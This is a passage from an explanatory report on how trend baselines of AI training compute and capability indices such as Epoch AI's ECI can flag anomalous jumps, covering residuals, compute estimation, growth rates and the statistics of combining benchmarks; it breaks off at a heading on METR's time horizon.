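# Can Baselines of Normal AI Training Compute and Capability Growth Flag Anomalous Jumps?

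## What is a baseline, and what counts as an anomalous jump?

The computing power that goes into leading AI models has grown at a fairly steady rate for years, and the models' scores on standard tests have risen with it. An analyst can fit a trend to either series and measure how widely past models scattered around it. The trend and its scatter form the baseline against which the analyst judges each new model. A model far above the baseline may reflect a breakthrough in method, a change in the pace of research, a faulty measurement or a false report, and the analyst cannot tell which from the distance alone.

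### Training, compute and benchmarks

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, engineers run text through the model in short pieces (tokens), compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. In later stages, they reward the model for good answers or solved problems. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this whole process takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public records of AI models, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 XL (2019) and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (2023), ten thousand times as much. The GPT-4 figure is a rough estimate from public information, with a 90% interval of 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

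A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks are useful only for a while, because models soon score close to the maximum, which is called saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both probably ace WinoGrande, an older test, while a model as weak as GPT-2 would score zero on the hard mathematics of FrontierMath. It is hard to tell from such scores how far apart two models are. Tracking long trends therefore requires a measure that covers a wider range of ability. Examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

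A frontier model is one that scored higher, or used more compute, than every model before it. Epoch AI scored 149 models for the period from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted its trend to the 17 that set a new record on the ECI.

### Why growth by a constant factor makes a straight line

Suppose the largest training runs start at 10²⁴ FLOP and grow fourfold every year. The yearly values are then 1, 4, 16 and 64 × 10²⁴. On an ordinary chart, these values form a curve that gets steeper every year, so each year looks like a break with the past. Their base-10 logarithms are 24.0, 24.6, 25.2 and 25.8, which rise by 0.6 each year. In general, if compute after t years is C₀ × gᵗ, its logarithm is log C₀ + t × log g, a straight line with slope log g. A logarithmic chart spaces values by their logarithms, so equal distances represent equal factors. A bend in the line then means that the growth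 factor has changed.

Time horizons also need a logarithmic scale. The journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. On an ordinary axis that extends to 3 hours, the first two models would sit almost at zero. The ECI needs no conversion because frontier scores already rise roughly in a straight line over time. Ho and colleagues gave their statistical model no information about dates or compute, so this trend is a finding about the data rather than a result of the method.

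### The line and its scatter

Since April 2024 the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI's trend line. A new model's residual is the difference between its score and the value the line predicts for its release date. Whether a model 6 points above the line is remarkable depends on how closely earlier models followed it. If their residuals had a standard deviation of 2 points, 95% of new models should land within about 4 points of the line, or 5 to 6 if the fit rests on only ten or so records and the slope is uncertain. A residual of 6 falls outside that range, called the prediction interval. If the standard deviation were 4 points, the same model would be unremarkable.

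The new score is also an estimate. When Epoch AI ran this analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is nearly 7 points wide, larger than the residual in the example.

AI Impacts, a research project that looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology, had the same difficulty with ships, cotton gins and many other technologies. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calls a leap "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend. Many of the other leaps were ahead of the best-guess trend line only because the data were too sparse or too noisy to produce a reliable one. AI baselines based on a dozen or so frontier data points are not obviously more reliable.

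### An outlier, a level jump and a slope change

Take an index that grows by 15 points a year and has a reading every four months, so that each reading should be 5 points above the last. Something happens at the fourth reading. Leaving out the scatter, the series could continue in any of these ways:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 125 | 130 |
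| Single outlier | 100 | 105 | 110 | 121 | 120 | 125 | 130 |
| Level jump | 100 | 105 | 110 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 136 |
| Slope change | 100 | 105 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |

With a single outlier, one reading is 6 points too high and the next is back on the line. With a level jump, the series rises once and then grows at the old rate, so the residual stays at 6 indefinitely. With a slope change, the rate of growth doubles and the residual keeps growing, from 5 to 10 to 15 to 20.

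These mean very different things for the future. A year after the level jump, the index is still 6 points ahead of the old forecast, while a year after the slope change it is 20 points ahead and the gap is widening. Yet at the fourth reading the three series stand at 121, 121 and 120, and with ordinary scatter nobody could tell them apart. The outlier becomes clear at the fifth reading. Separating the level jump from the slope change takes longer, since two noisy residuals of 6 and 10 could come from either. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts researchers kept the old growth rate as their best guess after one leap and started a new, faster trend only after two leaps in a row.

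Best-so-far series, the usual kind in AI, include only record scores. In the outlier row, the reading of 120 is not a record, so it is left out, and the mistaken 121 stands as the frontier until a model scores 125, eight months later. An overstated score therefore looks like a jump followed by a lull, rather than a spike that falls back.

Real data can also jump in level and start rising faster at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted four measures of capability. On three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one line to ordinary models and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models had jumped to a higher level and were improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts allowed,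 a single straight line predicted best.

An analyst's choice of models can also change the conclusion. Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. When the chart also includes the company's unreleased models, a change in slope fits instead.

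### Months ahead of trend

Six points on an index mean little to most people. Dividing the residual by the baseline's monthly growth converts it into time:

months ahead of trend = residual ÷ (growth per year ÷ 12)

At 15 points a year, the baseline rises 1.25 points a month, so a model 6 points above it is about five months ahead of the trend (6 ÷ 1.25 = 4.8). For a quantity that grows by a constant factor, the same division works on logarithms. If compute grows fourfold a year, a training run with twice the expected compute is half a year ahead (log 2 ÷ log 4 = 0.5).

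The number of months a jump represents depends heavily on the baseline slope it is divided by. Before April 2024 the best ECI score was rising by only about 8.3 points a year, and at that rate the same 6 points equal almost 9 months. Even the newer slope has a 90% interval of 13 to 18 points a year, so the result ranges from 4 to 5.5 months. A claim that a model is "five months ahead" is incomplete without the trend it refers to and the years used to fit it.

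AI Impacts used an older version of this measure, in years, that starts from the last data point instead of a fitted line. If a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800, the 200 new units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. This subtraction prevents a long gap in the record from being counted as a jump. If a century passes with no progress and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives all at once, the discontinuity is zero.

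Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models were probably ahead of trend, but the intervals overlap, and the size of the Mythos jump remains quite uncertain.

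### What could explain a departure

People usually attribute a jump to a better method, and sometimes they are right. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier in that year was a reasoning model, and they think this probably explains the faster progress.

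More compute can produce a jump without any new idea. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Multiplying compute by ten adds about 0.39 units, while the frontier gains 0.55 units a year. A developer who used ten times the compute predicted by the trend could therefore expect to be about 8 months ahead. The estimate ranges from 6 to 10 months because the estimated effect of compute differs between the model families in their data. Spending after training also matters. Reports of serious software vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to companies for securing their software. Epoch AI points out that this access came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so the surge might reflect the amount of searching more than the model's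 ability.

A jump could also occur because AI is speeding up AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable systems, which then find further improvements. Shortages of computing power and difficulty fitting AI into real work could weaken the loop. This explanation attracts the most concern because the departure from the baseline could keep growing, whereas other developers can close the lead gained from a single large training run.

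A jump can also be a measurement artefact, a change in a score that comes from how someone measured it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader two months earlier. Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few were left that could show its upper limit. The low end of that interval is below the previous record. Artefacts can also hide a jump. On several nearly saturated cybersecurity tests, Mythos Preview looked no better than GPT-5.5, and the gap appeared only when harder tests came out.

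Finally, the report may be false, or readers may misunderstand it. A developer can overstate a score or leave part of the compute out of the total. The confusion over Mythos Preview was an honest mistake. There were published results for both an early version and a much stronger April version, and some of the people who saw no lead over GPT-5.5 were looking at results for the early one.

The shape of a departure from the baseline only partly helps identify its cause. A faulty score tends to produce an outlier, an unusually large training run a jump in level, and automated research a change in slope. But a new method can change both level and slope, as reasoning models seem to have done, and a change in the benchmarks can look like any of the three. Several causes can also occur together. Epoch AI notes that over the same few months of 2024, developers gave models more computing time for each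 answer, relied more on reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning.

### Detecting is one task, explaining another

Detection needs only dated scores and a rule for raising an alarm, but false alarms can be common. When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average, and they recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Scores that stay on the baseline also don't prove that nothing has changed, because slower growth in compute could offset faster research driven by AI and leave every model on the trend line.

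Explaining a jump requires different evidence from detecting one, such as how much compute the developer used, what changed in the training method, and how researchers spend their time. When METR, the nonprofit that publishes the time horizons, studied Anthropic in 2026, it asked separately whether the company's capabilities were growing faster and how much of any speed-up was due to AI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR needed only benchmark scores to estimate the new growth rate, at 1.9 times the old one. To attribute most of the speed-up to AI, it drew on about 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. Even then, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted as open to "multiple plausible interpretations".

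### Who wants such an alarm

Forecasters want to know how often trends break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined how common large leaps are in technology generally, as a guide to how likely one is in AI. Evaluators need to know when their tests have become too easy for the models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 with progressively harder tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes that model as a step up in a field that was already advancing quickly.

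Chan and colleagues argue that laws, retraining and public understanding already take years to catch up with a new technology, and may not speed up when AI does. Policymakers also have to decide what companies must report, even though they can't see most of the relevant research. AI companies have written the rate of progress into their own safety policies, so what a company must do under its own rules can depend on whether a trend has changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

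## How is a normal range for training compute established?

Developers of leading models seldom publish how much compute they used, so most points on a chart of training compute are outsiders' estimates. The normal range depends on how accurate those estimates are as well as on how regularly compute has grown.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

One method counts operations. For each training token, the computer runs the model forward to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. So:

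training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) applies this formula to several unnamed models in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the formula includes only the active parameters.

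The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database of models. The guide's example is iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT. OpenAI reported that it took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so with an assumed utilisation of 30%, the run comes to 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

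Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation is usually a guess, and that guess can change how a model is classified. Another of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50%, its training compute is just above 10²³ FLOP, the threshold at which the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. At 30%, it would be about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, below that threshold.

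When a paper gives enough detail, an analyst can estimate compute both by counting operations and from the hardware used, then compare the results. OpenAI did this in a 2018 analysis usually called *AI and Compute* but listed on its site as *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, the operation count was 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the hardware-based estimate was 5.0 × 10¹⁷. The two estimates differed more for a 2016 project that trained 12,800 small networks to search for a good design, at 1.9 × 10²¹ and 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP respectively.

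For models with neither kind of information, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. These estimates are no use for finding anomalies, because if a developer discovers a much more efficient method, its model will appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI warns against using them to study how benchmarks relate to compute.

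### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, each representing a 90% interval. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. An entry can still be Confident if utilisation is the only input that had to be guessed. MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, is Likely because its developers did not report the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. GPT-4 is Speculative because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. The labels are coarse, and Epoch AI's specific interval for GPT-4, a factor of 2 to 3 in either direction, is far narrower than its label implies.

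Estimates for more recent commercial models often start from even less information. Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments by Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". It put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly by scaling up from an older Anthropic model and partly by comparison with GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. If an analyst estimates a model's compute by assuming that it resembles its rivals, the estimate will tend to fall near the rivals' trend, however much compute the developer used.

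The European Commission asks for much more accuracy from developers, who can measure their own chips. A developer may use any estimation method that is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and should document its assumptions. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the AI Act itself, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or once it becomes clear that it will. The Commission must keep data it obtains through supervision confidential, so European regulators could end up with a far more precise compute baseline than anyone outside has.

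### How fast training compute grows

In 2024 Epoch AI fitted trends to 333 training compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counted as notable if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, was historically important, was widely used or had a paper with more than 1,000 citations. Training compute for these models grew 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Epoch AI calculated the interval by refitting the trend to 1,000 random resamples of the data.

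The study also looked at models that ranked among the ten largest when they were released. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year (3.6 to 4.9). Epoch AI recommended four- to fivefold growth a year as the baseline for what to expect in the future.

The latest figure is close to this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for the five largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The database behind these figures has grown to more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, though many have no usable compute estimate.

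Extrapolating from a single model roughly tests the trend. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. At fourfold growth a year, the largest model should have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that these models used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, respectively. This test favors the trend because the analysts chose the growth rate after seeing both models. With only data from before GPT-3, they would have had to pick a rate between threefold and sevenfold. Grok 4 is a fairer test because xAI released it in July 2025, after the study. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 predicts 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that month, and fivefold growth predicts about 8 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶.

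### The rate depends on which models count

Epoch AI found very different growth rates in the same database, depending on the models it included:

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest at release | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest at release | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
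| All notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models at release | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2 |

Language models grew so quickly at first because they started small. Around 2020 they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, and after that they could grow only as fast as the biggest budgets. An analyst who kept using the rate of 9.5-fold a year would have mistaken normal growth for a slump. A training run that uses ten times the compute predicted by the trend is 20 months ahead if the trend is 4.1-fold a year, but only 12 months ahead if it is 9.5-fold.

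The estimated growth rate depends more on the kind of definition than on the exact cut-off. When Epoch AI varied the size of the top group from 5 models to 20, the rate stayed between 5.15- and 5.44-fold a year. Epoch AI's older rule, which selected models well above the average compute of their time, gave 3.7-fold growth a year on the same data instead of 5.3-fold.

### AlphaGo Zero

The choice of models matters most when one is far from the rest. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind published in October 2017, learned by playing a huge number of games against itself. It cost an estimated $35 million to train, while GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million almost three years later.

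OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute included AlphaGo Zero in the trend. It covered well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and its headline comparison was a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. It found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. If compute had kept growing at that rate, the largest run would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero by the time OpenAI released GPT-3, but GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much. The researcher Alex Lyzhov pointed this out in 2021 and argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. AlphaGo Zero was so extreme that it made growth look very fast before 2018 and very slow afterward.

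A larger dataset resolved much of the conflict. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled data on 123 systems released since 1952 for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They found that compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. Although growth became much faster, they saw no jump in compute at the transition, and dating the transition to 2012 barely changed their results. When they restricted their data to the years that OpenAI had studied, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure.

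Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain the data as two trends. They kept AlphaGo Zero but placed it in a separate group of very large corporate models, which began in late 2015 with compute two to three orders of magnitude above the existing trend. This group's compute doubled only about every 10 months, while smaller models continued on the existing trend. The grouping was partly judged by eye, because the researchers first picked the models that looked unusual and then set a statistical threshold that selected them. Other thresholds made little difference to the growth rates, but the researchers said they were not confident in the distinction.

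The paper also charts record-setting models alone. With AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master included, seven models set records between 2016 and 2022. Without those two, the number rises to nine, because several later models no longer have to beat AlphaGo Zero's training compute. The doubling time in the paper's table falls from 8.5 to 7.5 months, although the text gives the slower figure as about a year. With so few records, neither doubling time is very reliable.

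Epoch AI's 2024 study excluded both AlphaGo systems from its preferred trend for the largest models, arguing that they are poor guides to modern AI because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowered the best-fit growth rate since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

That exclusion is reasonable for forecasting the size of language models but less suitable for an alarm, because AlphaGo Zero is the kind of jump an alarm should catch. An analyst can leave such a model out when fitting the trend line and still test it against the line afterwards. But removing the largest outliers also reduces the scatter in the data, so the normal range comes out narrower than it would have for an analyst at the time.

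### How far above the trend is unusual?

Epoch AI reports how well each of its trends predicted models held out of the fit, which measures the scatter around the trend. For models that ranked among the ten largest when released, with the AlphaGo systems excluded and a change of slope in 2018, the mean squared error was 0.51. Epoch AI does not give the unit, but only base-10 logarithms are consistent with its intervals for the growth rate. The typical error is then √0.51 ≈ 0.71 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 5. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of models fall within 1.43 orders of magnitude of the trend, so a run would need to be about 27 times above the trend to stand out. That is more than two years of growth at 4.2-fold a year.

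This range is wide partly because it reaches back to 2010 and covers models of many kinds. It also describes the whole top group, whose largest member normally sits some way above the line. A second estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which reports growth of 4.8-fold a year (4.1 to 5.6) and an R² of 0.91. R² is the share of the variation in compute that the line accounts for. The scatter follows from it:

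scatter = slope × spread of release dates × √((1 − R²) ÷ R²)

The slope is 0.68 orders of magnitude a year. If the release dates are spread evenly over six years, their standard deviation is 1.73 years and the scatter is 0.68 × 1.73 × 0.31 ≈ 0.37 orders of magnitude. Two standard deviations then correspond to a factor of 5.5. Assuming ten years instead of six would raise the factor to about 17.

Even on the narrower estimate, the error in the new model's own compute figure has to go on top. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, which gives these approximate thresholds:

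| Source of the compute figure | Error either way | Multiple of the trend needed | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figure | 30% | 6× | 13 |
| Epoch AI, Confident | factor of 3 | 9× | 17 |
| Epoch AI, Likely | factor of 10 | 27× | 25 |
| Epoch AI, Speculative | factor of 31 | 90× | 35 |

These thresholds are somewhat too high because the past scatter already contains some estimation error, but a proper prediction interval would also include uncertainty about the trend line, which would raise them. Either way, a compute alarm is not very sensitive. Under the relationship between compute and capability that Ho and colleagues found, a run six times above trend would bring about half a year of extra capability. A developer that reported its compute accurately could still gain that much from scale alone and remain inside the normal range.

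### Why the baseline is becoming less informative

The largest training runs no longer reliably produce the best models. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). With fivefold growth a year, they would have used more than 50 times its compute by the end of that period. The largest runs kept growing at about that rate, but some, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

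GPT-5 is the best-known apparent exception to the growth trend in training compute. Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times the compute of the last, and continuing the pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it did better on many useful tasks such as coding.

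Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training, the later stages of training, and especially on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New post-training methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of improved post-training could match $202 million spent the old way. OpenAI could in theory have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it lacked the time, enough problems to train on and spare compute for experiments, and it faced pressure from competitors to release something. Epoch AI has no inside information on these decisions and calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate.

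Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, and once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, further growth requires a larger total compute budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to estimate from outside, because an outsider usually doesn't know how many of the model's attempts the developer discarded. The six-operations formula assumes that the model learns from every token it processes, but in reinforcement learning the model generates many attempts and may learn from only some of them. Suppose a model generates 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best ten. Generating takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the total is 100 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 260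 units of work, while the formula applied to the ten answers gives 60. The European Commission tells developers who generate private training data this way to count all 100 answers.

Analysts also disagree about what belongs in the total. The Commission leaves out failed experiments, the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and the compute behind a larger "parent" model whose outputs train a smaller one. Epoch AI records compute for fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in a separate column from its main compute figure. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run. Analysts can therefore honestly report different totals for the same model, which makes it harder to assess claims that a developer achieved a lot with little compute, such as those about the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

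Experiments are probably the largest omission from a baseline of final training runs. According to media reports analysed by Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a newer Epoch AI dataset that estimates all the compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. A surge in experiments would show up against a baseline for total compute, but it could not be tied to a particular model.

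Secrecy affects the latest part of the trend most. Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run in a summary that includes data from July 2026. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would have been about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that month. Developers may have fallen behind the trend, or they may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate the compute.

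Growth in training compute will probably slow somewhat in any case. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year while developers' chip supplies grow only 2.5-fold, the share of the supply that each run uses will double every year. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, and runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that with training time fixed at one year, compute would grow only 3.2-fold a year (2.3 to 4.3). After two years at that rate, a baseline still rising 4.8-fold a year would be more than twice the real trend. Even if a run's compute were measured accurately, it would then have to be about 13 times the real trend to trigger the alarm.

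## How is normal growth in capability measured?

A compute baseline misses improvements from better methods, so analysts also fit trends to broad measures of what models can do, such as the ECI and METR's time horizon.

### Why a single benchmark makes a poor baseline

A benchmark can distinguish between models only when their scores fall between its floor and its ceiling. The floor is 0% on most tests, but 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, because of random guessing. The ceiling can be below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. Epoch AI points out that models improve so quickly that they spend little time between the two.

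Even when models improve at a steady rate, their scores on any one benchmark barely move at first, then climb steeply, then level off. An analyst who used those scores as a baseline would wrongly report an acceleration followed by a slowdown.

Figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ECI show roughly how long a benchmark stays useful. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 points on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, frontier models make that gain in about 10 months on ARC-AGI and a little over two years on WeirdML. A baseline has to cover a longer period, so an analyst has to combine several benchmarks.

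### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI borrows from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. If capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope α determines how sharply scores rise around that point.

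ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so its expected score is σ(0.21 × 4.6) = 72% on ARC-AGI and σ(0.08 × 4.6) = 59% on WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% and 39%, respectively. ARC-AGI separates these two models more clearly, but WeirdML remains informative over a much wider range of capability.

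Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance. Analysts infer them from models that attempted more than one benchmark. Take two imaginary tests, each with a slope of 0.1, and three models:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

Solving the formula for the gap gives C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α. Model A's capability therefore equals the difficulty of the easy test. Model B is 20 points above the easy test and 10 points below the hard one, so the hard test is 30 points harder than the easy one. Model C is 10 points above the hard test, which puts it 40 points above Model A, although Models A and C have no test in common.

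The comparison depends entirely on Model B. If its developer had reported 95% on the easy test instead of 88%, the gap between the tests would grow by almost 10 points, and so would Model C's lead over Model A. In real data, many models link each pair of tests, so one inaccurate score distorts the comparison less. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a model's ECI can shift slightly when new results arrive for other models.

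The example also gives only differences. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to choose two values to set the scale, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

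### The ECI's data and its slope

Ho and colleagues fitted their model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or about seven benchmarks per model. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used a consistent set-up, and others from outside sources whose set-ups varied. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

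Among models that set a new record on release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" on the rescaled index is the June 2024 version, one unit on the old scale equals about 24 points on the new one, so the rate is about 13 points a year. This rate is the slope of a single line covering the periods before and after the pace changed in 2024, so it falls between the 8 points a year that Epoch AI found before April 2024 and the 15 it found afterwards.

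The scale is least reliable at the top. Most models score close to zero on a hard benchmark when it is new, so its difficulty is hard to estimate from their scores. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. A frontier model's capability score depends heavily on these benchmarks because the model has nearly saturated the older ones.

Epoch AI has since changed the fitting method. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and the new method estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where they are informative. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes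 its position relative to them. An analyst testing a new model against the trend should take the whole series from the same version of the index, because a difference between versions could look like a jump in capability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

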